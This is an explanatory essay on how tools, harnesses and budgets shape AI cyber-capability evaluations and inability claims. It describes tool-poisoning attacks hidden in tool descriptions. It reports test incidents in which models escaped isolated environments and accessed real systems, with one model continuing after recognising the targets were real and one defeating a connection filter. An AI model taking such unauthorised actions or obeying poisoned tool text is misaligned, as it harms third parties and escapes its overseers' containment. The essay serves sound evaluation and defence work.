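In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached Critical, its highest cybersecurity threshold. The company promised to extend its framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training and deployment. The announcement did not mention any change to how OpenAI chooses tools for capability tests.

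Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the threshold. It said Astra could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, "with the right tools and access". OpenAI therefore can't claim that Astra lacks this level of capability, whatever tools people attach to it, and has to rely on safeguards instead. The choice of tools still matters for weaker models and other kinds of risk, where a low score may be the main reason for considering a model safe.

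In November, OpenAI brought in four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, as embedded assessors to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The safety argument depends mostly on these three areas once a model is too capable for developers to claim that it is unable to cause serious harm.

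## What published cyber tests give the model

Recent cyber tests usually give the model a command line, ordinary security or debugging programs and a large budget. OpenAI describes its models' tools in some detail but does not name an MCP server. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic have published results in posts that do not list the tools. Since a command line can do the job of most thin wrappers, these tests are more likely to lack thick wrappers, commercial software and services outside the test network.

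### Tools and budgets in recent tests

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has one of the clearer descriptions of what the model was given. For capture-the-flag challenges, the model had a headless Linux machine with common attack tools already installed, and it could type any other command as a person would. The card does not name the tools or give a token budget.

OpenAI also had to make a form of inability claim, that GPT-5.5 was below its Critical threshold. It had the model search browsers and other well-protected software for weaknesses, using a research harness that could follow many leads at once over several days. GPT-5.5 found promising flaws but never produced a complete working attack. The main obstacle was judgement about which leads to pursue and how to turn a crash into something an attacker could control. A server that only operates a debugger would not supply that judgement,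 but a thick wrapper might supply some of it. OpenAI's harness already included automatic checks on the model's progress, though.

Astra later crossed the threshold with equally ordinary tools, so a missing tool can't cast doubt on the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on a browser and an operating system. Astra had the standard Codex harness, the targets' source code, web access, up to 64 subagents, and common tools such as debuggers and disassemblers (programs that turn machine instructions into readable form). OpenAI's experts supervised but were not allowed to contribute ideas. Astra produced a working attack on one build of the browser after 29 hours and needed another 12 to adapt it to the official release. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

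The tools matter more for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Astra replaced. On a reverse-engineering benchmark, Sol solved 68.7% of the challenges within four attempts, while Astra solved 99.2%, leaving little room for better tools to help. The card does not name the analysis software the agents had, so a reader can't tell whether Sol would have solved more with better software.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's exploit tests, which used two public benchmarks from university researchers. In ExploitBench, the model has to write attacks for 41 weaknesses, since repaired, in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. ExploitGym covers 898 repaired weaknesses in a wider range of software and runs each model in its developer's recommended harness. The post does not list the operating system or installed programs. Anthropic's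 later system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 also uses both benchmarks.

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University, gives the fullest description of an attacker's machine. The researchers tested six models on 15 real web applications and eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total. They supplied the common programs from Kali Linux, extra tools chosen from their own experience of penetration testing, and short instructions for using them.

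AISI's main cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI describes its ranges in more detail in a separate paper, so "not listed" in the table refers only to AISI's posts.

| Test and model | Machine and programs | Internet | Limit per attempt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview | Not listed | Not stated | 100 million tokens | 3 of 10 attempts |
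| OpenAI, capture-the-flag, GPT-5.5 | Linux, common attack programs | Not stated | Not stated | Too high for the test to be useful |
| OpenAI, 15 cyber-range scenarios, GPT-5.5 | Not listed | Not stated | Not stated | 14 scenarios, each solved at least once in 16 attempts |
| Cheng and colleagues, ExploitBench, Mythos Preview | Not listed | Not stated | 300 turns | Full attack on 21 of 41 weaknesses |
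| Cheng and colleagues, ExploitGym, Mythos Preview | Claude Code; programs not listed | Not stated | Two hours | 157 of 898 weaknesses |
| OpenAI, expert-supervised tests, Astra | Codex, source code, debuggers, disassemblers | Web access | Not stated | Working attacks on both targets |
| OpenAI, Irregular's FrontierCyber, Astra | Not listed | None | Not stated | 86 of 226 challenges |
| Liu and colleagues, web applications, GPT-5.5 | Kali programs, extra tools, instructions | Isolated targets | 150 steps, two hours | 16.1% |
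| Liu and colleagues, company networks, GPT-5.5 | Kali programs, extra tools, instructions | Isolated targets | 500 steps, two hours | 31.7% |

The scores are not comparable across rows, because the tasks differ and some tests count the best of several attempts.

### Installed tools that agents do not use

An agent may not use all the programs a test provides. In AgentCyberRange, the agents mostly sent web requests with curl, a basic command-line program, and wrote their own Python scripts. On the web applications, only GPT-5.5 visibly used a specialist program to look for hidden pages. On one company network, it failed to break into a machine with Metasploit, then succeeded in a separate attempt with an exploit it wrote itself.

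A tool server might have changed this a little, since its tool descriptions are part of the model's input and remind the model that the tools exist. But the agents already had written instructions for the installed programs, and a short script was probably just as good for some jobs.

A better tool might address one weakness of the agents, which missed most of the web applications' flaws because they never reached the right page. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions from the starting page but only 11% of those six away. When Liu and colleagues told the agents which pages to examine, success rates rose by up to 22 percentage points. A server that mapped a website thoroughly would supply some of the same information, so a score from this benchmark could understate what an attacker with a good mapping tool would achieve. But ordinary web scanners have had the same problem for years,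 and a free server that merely runs one of them would have it too.

### Steps, tokens and hours

The kind of limit a test sets also affects how useful a server appears. If a server combines ten commands into one call and the test counts each call as a step, the agent saves nine steps every time, even though the server has added no expertise. Under a token limit, the saving could be much smaller, and the server's tool descriptions would use some of the allowed tokens. A two-hour limit puts reverse-engineering suites at a disadvantage because they are slow to analyse large programs.

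Attackers rarely face these limits in the same form. A test in which a server makes no difference within 150 steps is weak evidence about whether it would help an attacker who can leave an agent running for a week.

### Budget and model version on AISI's ranges

AISI's results show how much a score can change with the token limit, even when the tools probably stay the same. For its shorter cyber tasks, AISI normally caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models released at different times. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives GPT-5.5's results on the six longest of these tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with the cap, and all six on every attempt without it.

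AISI acknowledges that the cap and its simple scaffold understate what models can do. This setup is reasonable for measuring a trend, but a developer that used the capped scores to claim that its model lacks a capability would be relying on scores that AISI itself expects to be too low.

The ranges allow 40 times as many tokens, but Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached 100 million, and AI Security Institute staff expected it to do better with more. Its average of 22 completed steps out of 32 and Claude Opus 4.6's average of 16 therefore measure performance at only one token budget.

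The version of the model also mattered. AISI first tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a copy saved partway through the model's development), which completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. A newer checkpoint with the same name completed it in six of ten. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it did in three of ten attempts.

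The first of these differences could be due to chance. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, a split at least as uneven as three and six would occur more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely, because the earlier checkpoint never completed that range.

OpenAI's system card reports that AISI found GPT-5.5 succeeded in one of ten attempts at The Last Ones, while AISI later reported three in ten. Chance would easily explain the difference, and so might a different checkpoint or harness. Comparisons between companies depend on which result is used. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5's later score equals that of the early Mythos Preview checkpoint and is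 half that of the newer one.

ExploitBench results allow a rough comparison between changing the harness and changing the model. In the standard harness, only Mythos Preview gained full control of the target program, which it did for 21 weaknesses. One other model did so for two, but only with a proprietary scaffold. By September, Astra had a perfect score. The improvement since Mythos Preview is probably smaller than it looks, because OpenAI allowed Astra five attempts at each weakness and warns that it may have benefited from remembering old ones.

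Extra time can sometimes make up for a weaker model. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports tests by the security company XBOW in which a GPT-5.5 agent given more time often equalled or beat Mythos Preview at a lower cost.

AISI did not vary the tools, so its results don't show that tools matter less than the budget or the checkpoint. Incalmo's effect on some older models was larger than any jump on AISI's ranges. But a tool server helps only with the tasks it suits, while the budget and the checkpoint affect every task. A developer with limited time would usually learn more by testing the final version of its model with a generous budget than by adding another thin wrapper.

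### Connecting a server through Inspect

Connecting an MCP server to a test takes little work. Inspect, AISI's free framework for building and running tests of AI models, can act as an MCP client. The evaluator names a server in the test's code, and Inspect starts the server or connects to its address, then offers its tools to the model alongside a shell. The evaluator can give the model only some of the tools, which avoids the problems that long tool lists cause.

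Inspect can connect to a server on the evaluator's own computer, at a remote address, or inside the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's commands run. A toolkit that attacks a cyber range should usually run in the sandbox, because the server can reach the target from there and any damage it does stays inside.

An evaluator who already uses Inspect can add a working server with a few lines of code. Replacing the whole harness takes more effort. Liu and colleagues built their own system because they found that general frameworks, including Inspect, gave limited support for running different companies' coding agents in the same way and for setting up many targets at once.

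Measuring a server's effect takes far more resources than connecting it. Ten attempts at AISI's range budget can use a billion tokens, and comparing results with and without a server doubles that. Ruling out a 10-point gain could take about 400 attempts in each condition, or up to 40 billion tokens for each. For a long range, it is often easier to include a promising toolkit than to establish whether it helps. A bad toolkit could lower the score, so at least a few attempts should use the plain harness.

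### Faulty, malicious and changing servers

An evaluator can't simply install a few hundred community servers and start the test. Many would fail to start, as in Afsar's random sample. Those failures are easy to see, but a server that starts normally and then returns incomplete results can make a model look less capable than it is. Finding that fault may take an engineer longer than adding the server did.

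Malicious servers are a different problem, because they can do harm through a tool's description alone. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studies this attack, called tool poisoning, in which the attacker hides an instruction in the description of a harmless-looking tool. A clock tool's description, for example, might include an instruction to read a private file before checking the time. The agent then reads the file with a legitimate file tool, so the attack can work without the clock tool ever running.

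Wang and colleagues wrote 1,348 such test cases for 45 real servers and tried them on 20 language model configurations. The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average and 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini. More capable models were often more vulnerable, apparently because they followed instructions better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in less than 3% of cases.

These figures measure what happens after an agent connects to a poisoned server, not how many public servers are poisoned, since the researchers wrote the malicious descriptions themselves. The models tested are also old. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of the attacks in an internal test of hidden instructions in outside content. That is encouraging, but Wang and colleagues found that hidden instructions written for tool results in other benchmarks almost never worked when moved into tool descriptions,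 so resistance to one kind of attack may be weak evidence of resistance to the other.

In a capability test, a poisoned description could waste the agent's budget or alter the values it sends to other tools, and the record might look like an ordinary failure. It could also expose passwords or the answers to private challenges. Security toolkits are especially hard to check, because legitimate descriptions of attack tools contain many of the words a reviewer would search for to find poisoned ones.

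Servers also change, and those in the official registry average more than three published versions each. If the harness downloads the newest version at the start of every run, attempts from the same week may use different tools. The operator of a remote server can also change it without publishing a new version. If two models are tested at different times, the difference in their scores could then partly reflect a server update.

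Benchmarks have the same problem. The version of ExploitGym that OpenAI used for Astra had 869 challenges instead of 898, ran entirely offline, and did not let the agent install software. The ban on installing software makes the evaluator's choice of tools matter more, because the agent can't download a missing program the way an attacker's agent could.

### When a test reaches the live internet

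Remote servers and online databases need an outside connection, which several cyber tests in 2026 showed can be dangerous. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

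The models had instructions to solve capture-the-flag challenges in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had left a connection open without either company knowing. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed the intrusions.

The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility early but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Three incidents in different scenarios are too few to show that newer models are safer.

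Adding a remote tool server would create the kind of outside connection that Anthropic believed it had ruled out, though its report does not name a tool server as a cause. Deliberate internet access has also led to problems. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, AISI reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online after researchers enabled network access for a test, but AISI found no resulting harm.

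Anthropic at first considered its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It later described them as both, citing the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The company paused external cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly halted its internal ones. In a follow-up post, it announced that METR would investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", partly because of the disclosures.

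### Fixed versions, local copies and isolated networks

Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by preparing the tools before the test. They can save one version of each server, along with the other software it needs, and use that copy for every run. They should also save the tool descriptions and compare them with what the model receives. A person can review a few dozen descriptions in an afternoon and would catch the cruder kinds of tool poisoning.

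The server should then run inside the sandbox, with only the files and passwords that the test requires. If a community server runs on the evaluator's own computer, the agent could exploit a weakness in the server to escape the sandbox and reach that computer.

Evaluators can store a local copy of the relevant records from a database. They can't copy a service such as a search engine for internet-facing systems, but they can record its answers to likely requests and replay them. An agent that makes an unexpected request will then get nothing back. Evaluators should count these empty replies, because a real attacker might have got further at those points.

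Isolation needs its own tests. Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet before the tests, and monitoring the logs while they ran, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It also thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. That precaution is easy to take, but it depends on the model following the prompt.

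Filters that allow only approved connections are not enough on their own to contain the strongest models. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra defeated one of three such filters, modelled on those in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI does not rely on any single layer of protection and places further barriers around these filters. A test that does not need the internet is safer with no outside connection.

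In XBOW's experiments, Mythos Preview performed worse without access to the running system than without the source code, even when the weakness was entirely in the code. Evaluators running an offline test therefore need working copies of their targets inside the isolated network, and those may take far longer to build than the tool servers take to install.

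## Whether free tools set a minimum for a test

Preparing a tool server for an isolated test takes work, and a developer could reasonably ask why a free program on GitHub should oblige it to do that work. The argument that it does has three premises:

1. A relevant threat actor can get the tool at almost no cost.
2. The tool may raise the model's performance on the harmful task.
3. An inability claim must hold for any harness the threat actor could realistically put together.

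If all three are true, a low score without the tool does not show that the model is unable to do the harmful thing.

Nobody appears to have published this exact argument, so it is a reconstruction, but its parts have published support. The third premise follows from Clymer and colleagues' broad definition of inability. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* similarly extends risk assessment to software that people may foreseeably integrate a model into. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) comes closest to the whole argument. It holds that tests can rule out misuse only if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, which may require attackers to lack certain models and tools. Evaluators can't keep a free toolkit from attackers, so they need to use it themselves or have something at least as good.

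The conclusion is only that the test has left open whether the model is dangerous. If the word "may" in the second premise covered every tool that could conceivably help, evaluators could never support an inability claim, because so many tools are public. A more workable reading is that evaluators need a specific reason to expect the tool to raise the score to the threshold. Incalmo's effect on older models is such a reason for toolkits that carry out expert steps, but there is no similar reason for another calendar server.

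### How cheaply attackers can improve an agent

Evidence for the first two premises is older than MCP. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed ways of improving a model after its main training, including tools, prompts and scaffolding. They estimated how much more computing power the main training would have needed to produce the same gain. For most techniques the answer was more than five times as much, and for some more than twenty times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues warned that such improvements could be hard to govern because many different people could make them. Their estimates used other researchers' results rather than new experiments, and each technique helped only with certain tasks.

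*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent without outside help. It tested five methods: repeating the task, letting each attempt run longer, having the model revise its prompt after a failure, fine-tuning the model on its own successes, and having the model redesign the agent's workflow.

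The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a fairly small model that anyone can download. On 36 challenges from a hacking competition for high-school students, it solved 58% at the first attempt. Eight hours on a high-end graphics processor, costing less than $36, raised the success rate to above 80%, a relative increase of more than 40%. Revising the prompt after each failure worked best.

Part of this gain comes from repeated attempts, because the baseline allowed only one and the improved figure counted a success in any of several. An attacker studying a copy of a program at home can retry as often as necessary, while one guessing passwords on a live system may lock the account after a few mistakes. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend assessing the two situations separately.

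They deliberately excluded outside tools, so their experiment doesn't directly show that free tools help. It does show that testing with a fixed harness can underestimate what an attacker can do on a very small budget, and the same attacker could also add tools.

Attackers also seem to hear about new methods. In the case of the 600 firewalls, AWS found attack plans that referred to academic research on AI hacking agents, and inferred that the attacker follows the field. This inference is uncertain, because an AI wrote the plans and may have added the references unprompted.

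Free tools set the minimum only for attackers with no money. A test for a well-funded group should take paid tools into account too.

### What ten failures can establish

Suppose a model attempts a cyber range ten times with only a shell and fails every time. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, *p*, the chance of ten failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. This is 5% when *p* is about 26% and smaller when *p* is higher, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 26%.

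More attempts without a success lower the bound. It is about 10% after 30 attempts and about 3% after 100, and getting below 1% takes 299.

These bounds apply only to the harness the evaluators used. The ten failures set no bound on the same model's success rate with HexStrike AI or any other added tool, and neither would a thousand more failures with the shell. To extend the result to an added tool, the developer needs a separate assumption about how much the tool helps. If it could show that a toolkit adds at most 20 percentage points, the bound with the toolkit would be 46%. If the 20 points were a 95% upper bound from another experiment, the developer could guarantee only 90% confidence in the total, because either bound might be wrong.

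A common measure called pass@*k* can hide even the uncertainty within one harness. It estimates the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. For a single task with *n* recorded attempts and *c* successes, the formula that Wei and colleagues use is:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If no attempt succeeded, *c* is zero, so the fraction equals 1 and the estimate is 0% for every *k*. But a model with a true success rate of 26% would succeed at least once in ten new attempts about 95% of the time. A developer that reports a pass@10 of 0% after ten attempts should therefore also report the upper bound.

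### Capable models that need only a shell

Anthropic left Incalmo out of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the reasoning that strong models can do without special tools. Research on harmless tasks partly supports this. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) compared four off-the-shelf coding agents with specialised agents for engineering simulations. On every benchmark, the best of the four at least matched the specialised agent's published score, and on one, all four scored 100% against the specialised agent's 91.7%. The comparison favours the general agents, though, because it takes the best of four and because they used recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The specialised agents' scores came from their original papers, which presumably used older models.

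*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, suggests why a shell might be enough. It hypothesizes that a few basics, such as a shell and a way to read and write files, greatly increase an agent's success, and that further scaffolding mostly makes the agent safer or more convenient to use.

Figures collected in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) fit this pattern. In tests of coding agents, GPT-4o's score ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness, while scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%.

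However, a narrow range among high scores may mean only that the tasks had become easy. In the engineering comparison, the four agents' scores were close together on easy benchmarks and far apart on hard ones. A dangerous-capability test that a model narrowly fails is hard for that model, so the choice of harness may still greatly affect the result.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested whether more capable models depend less on their scaffolds, using a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. Starace predicted in advance that they would, but the results did not support this. The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus's accuracy by as much as 28 points, and on the harder questions the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds. Starace compared ways of organising an agent's work, not tool servers, so the finding is more relevant to thick wrappers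 than to thin ones.

A result from the security company XBOW supports the same conclusion. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reports that switching the company's attack platform from a mix of Claude Sonnet and Gemini to GPT-5 raised its success rate on an internal benchmark from 55% to 79%. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 had been about as good at hacking as o3, which had been of little use to XBOW. The platform supplies tools designed for language models, a team of specialised agents and a coordinator to direct them.

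XBOW has a commercial interest in the result. It also did not run GPT-5 on the same tasks without the platform, so the figures do not measure how much the platform adds. They do suggest that two models that perform similarly in a simple harness can perform very differently with elaborate scaffolding. A developer therefore can't assume that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one just because both get the same score with only a shell.

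A strong model can use a shell in place of thin wrappers, but for thick wrappers a developer needs evidence that its own model can do so on tasks of similar difficulty.

### Separating the toolkit from the model

If a model succeeds only with an elaborate harness, the test may have measured the harness rather than the model. Wei and colleagues excluded outside help for this reason, writing that it "muddies the water" about whether the model contributed to the risk. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) makes a related criticism of ordinary benchmarks, that people often read scores as a property of the model alone. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on one set of programming tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

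Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, want safety research to measure how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to the rungs of a ladder. Some rungs, such as money, skills and tools, are already in place, and the model may add others. On this view, a toolkit that anyone can download is part of what the attacker already has.

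But that is a reason to include the toolkit on both sides of the comparison, not to leave it out. The invented figures below show how often an attacker succeeds with two different toolkits, one that needs someone to plan the attack and one that does nearly everything by itself:

| What the attacker has | Toolkit that needs a planner | Toolkit that works mostly alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model nor toolkit | 0% | 0% |
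| Model only | 5% | 5% |
| Toolkit only | 10% | 65% |
| Model and toolkit | 70% | 70% |

For an attacker without a toolkit, the model adds 5 points in both columns. For an attacker with the toolkit that needs a planner, the model adds 60 points. A test without that toolkit would miss nearly all of this gain. For an attacker with the toolkit that works mostly alone, the model adds 5 points, so a developer that looked only at the 70% would greatly overestimate the model's contribution.

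The objection is therefore right about how to interpret a success, but a test without the toolkit still cannot support a claim of inability. Evaluators can fill in the "toolkit only" row by running the toolkit on fixed rules, as with PentestChain, or by giving it to a person of the attacker's skill level, though this makes the test more expensive.

A developer may also be responsible for the harm even if someone else wrote the toolkit. Wei and colleagues note that American liability law may require developers to consider foreseeable modifications to their models. Whether attaching a public toolkit counts as a modification is a separate legal question.

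### Attackers who lack the skill to use a toolkit

A toolkit is little use to someone who can't get it running. Goemans and colleagues allow for this by accepting limited elicitation for unsophisticated attackers. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* adds that malicious actors differ in technical ability, subject knowledge and computing resources, which all affect how much they can get out of a model.

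The firewall attacker shows how uneven these skills can be. The harder attacks usually failed, yet AWS found so much AI-written custom software that it would normally suggest a well-resourced development team. A realistic test based on this attacker would include ready-made toolkits but no expert to repair them when they broke. An attacker's skill should therefore affect which tools a test includes, but it seldom justifies leaving them all out.

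Wei and colleagues argue that their methods could help less sophisticated attackers because the agent improves itself without expert knowledge. But researchers set up the experiments, so although the results show that the methods require no hacking expertise, a novice might still struggle to run them. The most direct test would be to give the model and a toolkit to volunteers with the attacker's level of skill, then see whether they could get both working on an isolated range.

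The attacker's skill also matters less when the harm comes from the scale of the attack, as it did with the firewalls. Goemans and colleagues' template considers whether a model moves an attacker up a skill level, and they acknowledge that future versions should also cover larger or more frequent attacks.

Lack of skill is a stronger objection in biology, where a novice may fail in the laboratory whatever the software. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol as people with only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage procedure. The trial can't rule out a small effect, and newer models may do better.

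### Tools that change faster than any list

By the time evaluators have agreed on a list of tools, repaired them and run the tests, attackers may be using something else. Nobody seems to have published this as an objection to a minimum, but it follows from the pace of change. AI now helps write most new tool servers, and the firewall attacker soon replaced HexStrike AI with a custom server. More capable AI can also shift the balance between attackers and defenders, which the Frontier Model Forum gives as a reason to keep threat models current.

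A minimum can also be a general standard instead of a list of tools. The closest published example is METR's (2024) guidelines for eliciting capabilities, which predate MCP. METR advised evaluators to give a model the best tools and scaffolding available. At minimum, the model should be able to reason step by step, use a command line and manage tasks too long for its input. A best-available standard stays current as new tools appear, and a developer can meet it with its own software if that works as well as the public toolkits.

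METR also separated "spurious" failures, which a small fix would remove, from "real" ones, which have no obvious fix. A crash in the test software causes a spurious failure. METR counted a failure as real if the ideal tool would take a lot of work to create or identify. Once someone publishes that tool for free, only the work of finding it remains. A real failure can therefore become spurious without any change to the model.

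An inability claim should therefore carry a date. A developer can support the claim "unable with the tools that were public on 1 March", and readers can use the date to judge when to ask for a new test. METR described its guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation, so the two kinds of failure may be hard to tell apart in practice.

### Including the tool

Evaluators can address the argument by testing the model with the tool, or with a harness that gets at least as much out of the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to connect its model to "whichever tools and plugins will maximize its performance" and to match its effort to the resources of relevant attackers. The assessment scores the company's framework 75% on this point and recommends giving more detail about those resources.

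The main drawback is having to rerun the test for every serious candidate. A tool can also lower a score. METR's remedy is to try several versions and use the one that does best. The highest of several noisy scores will tend to overstate the model's ability slightly, but that is the safer error when claiming that a model lacks an ability.

An agent's failure with one toolkit doesn't show that it would fail with another. Wei and colleagues suggest that evaluators should increase the number and length of attempts until the score stops rising, and should show that it has stopped. Evaluators could do the same with tools, but a plateau can be misleading. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, agents often got stuck repeating the same command, and a different harness might have helped them where extra time would not.

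### Showing that the tool makes no difference

A developer could instead argue that the tool would not have changed the result. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, show how easily this argument can go wrong. They ran the same models in different coding harnesses and found that success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points. Only the largest gap had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero.

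As in the comparisons of tool servers, an interval that includes zero may also include a gain large enough to matter, so the developer has to decide in advance how large a gain would still be compatible with its claim. The number of tokens used per solved task also differed by a factor of up to 40, so harnesses that look equal with a large token budget might perform very differently with a small one.

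To show that a tool makes no difference in the actual test, the developer has to run the test with the tool, which means including it anyway. Leaving out such tools therefore saves money only if evidence from cheaper tests carries over. For example, a developer might try a few thin wrappers on short tasks and use the results to exclude similar ones, which seems reasonable. Relying on results from an older model is riskier, because Starace found that the effect of a scaffold varied between models, and XBOW got far more from GPT-5 than from its predecessors.

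### Adding a safety margin

The third option is to require a score well below the threshold, which leaves room for tools the developer did not test. Only this option can cover tools that do not exist yet. METR (2024) proposed a margin for improvements made by the developer or by malicious outsiders, especially if someone steals the model. It roughly estimated the margin's size using agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. In an example safety framework, METR (2025) asks for both state-of-the-art elicitation and "appropriate safety margins".

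It is hard to say what margin is appropriate because the published effects vary so much. A margin of 30 points would cover the largest gains that Vats and Golev (8 points) and Starace (28 points) found. It would not cover a jump like the one Incalmo produced, from almost nothing to complete success, and a margin large enough to do so would rule out nearly every inability claim.

Gains measured on tasks that a model sometimes solves may also be a poor guide to gains on tasks it never solves. If one missing step blocks every attempt, a tool that supplies that step could raise the success rate from zero to nearly 100%.

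*Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* examines how much such improvements add over time, using Davidson and colleagues' measure of equivalent training compute. Even with a good forecast of this kind, a developer would still have to convert the extra compute into points on a particular test.

With a wide margin, a developer might restrict or delay a model that no toolkit would have made dangerous. The developer can keep the margin narrower by including at least one strong thick wrapper in the test, because the margin then only has to cover what later toolkits add beyond that wrapper.

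METR's guidelines suggest a way to check whether a margin was large enough. The evaluators state that they know of no easy way to greatly improve the model's performance, and another team then tries to find one. If developers repeated this exercise with newly published toolkits and reported the gains, they could base later margins on dangerous-capability tests instead of coding benchmarks.
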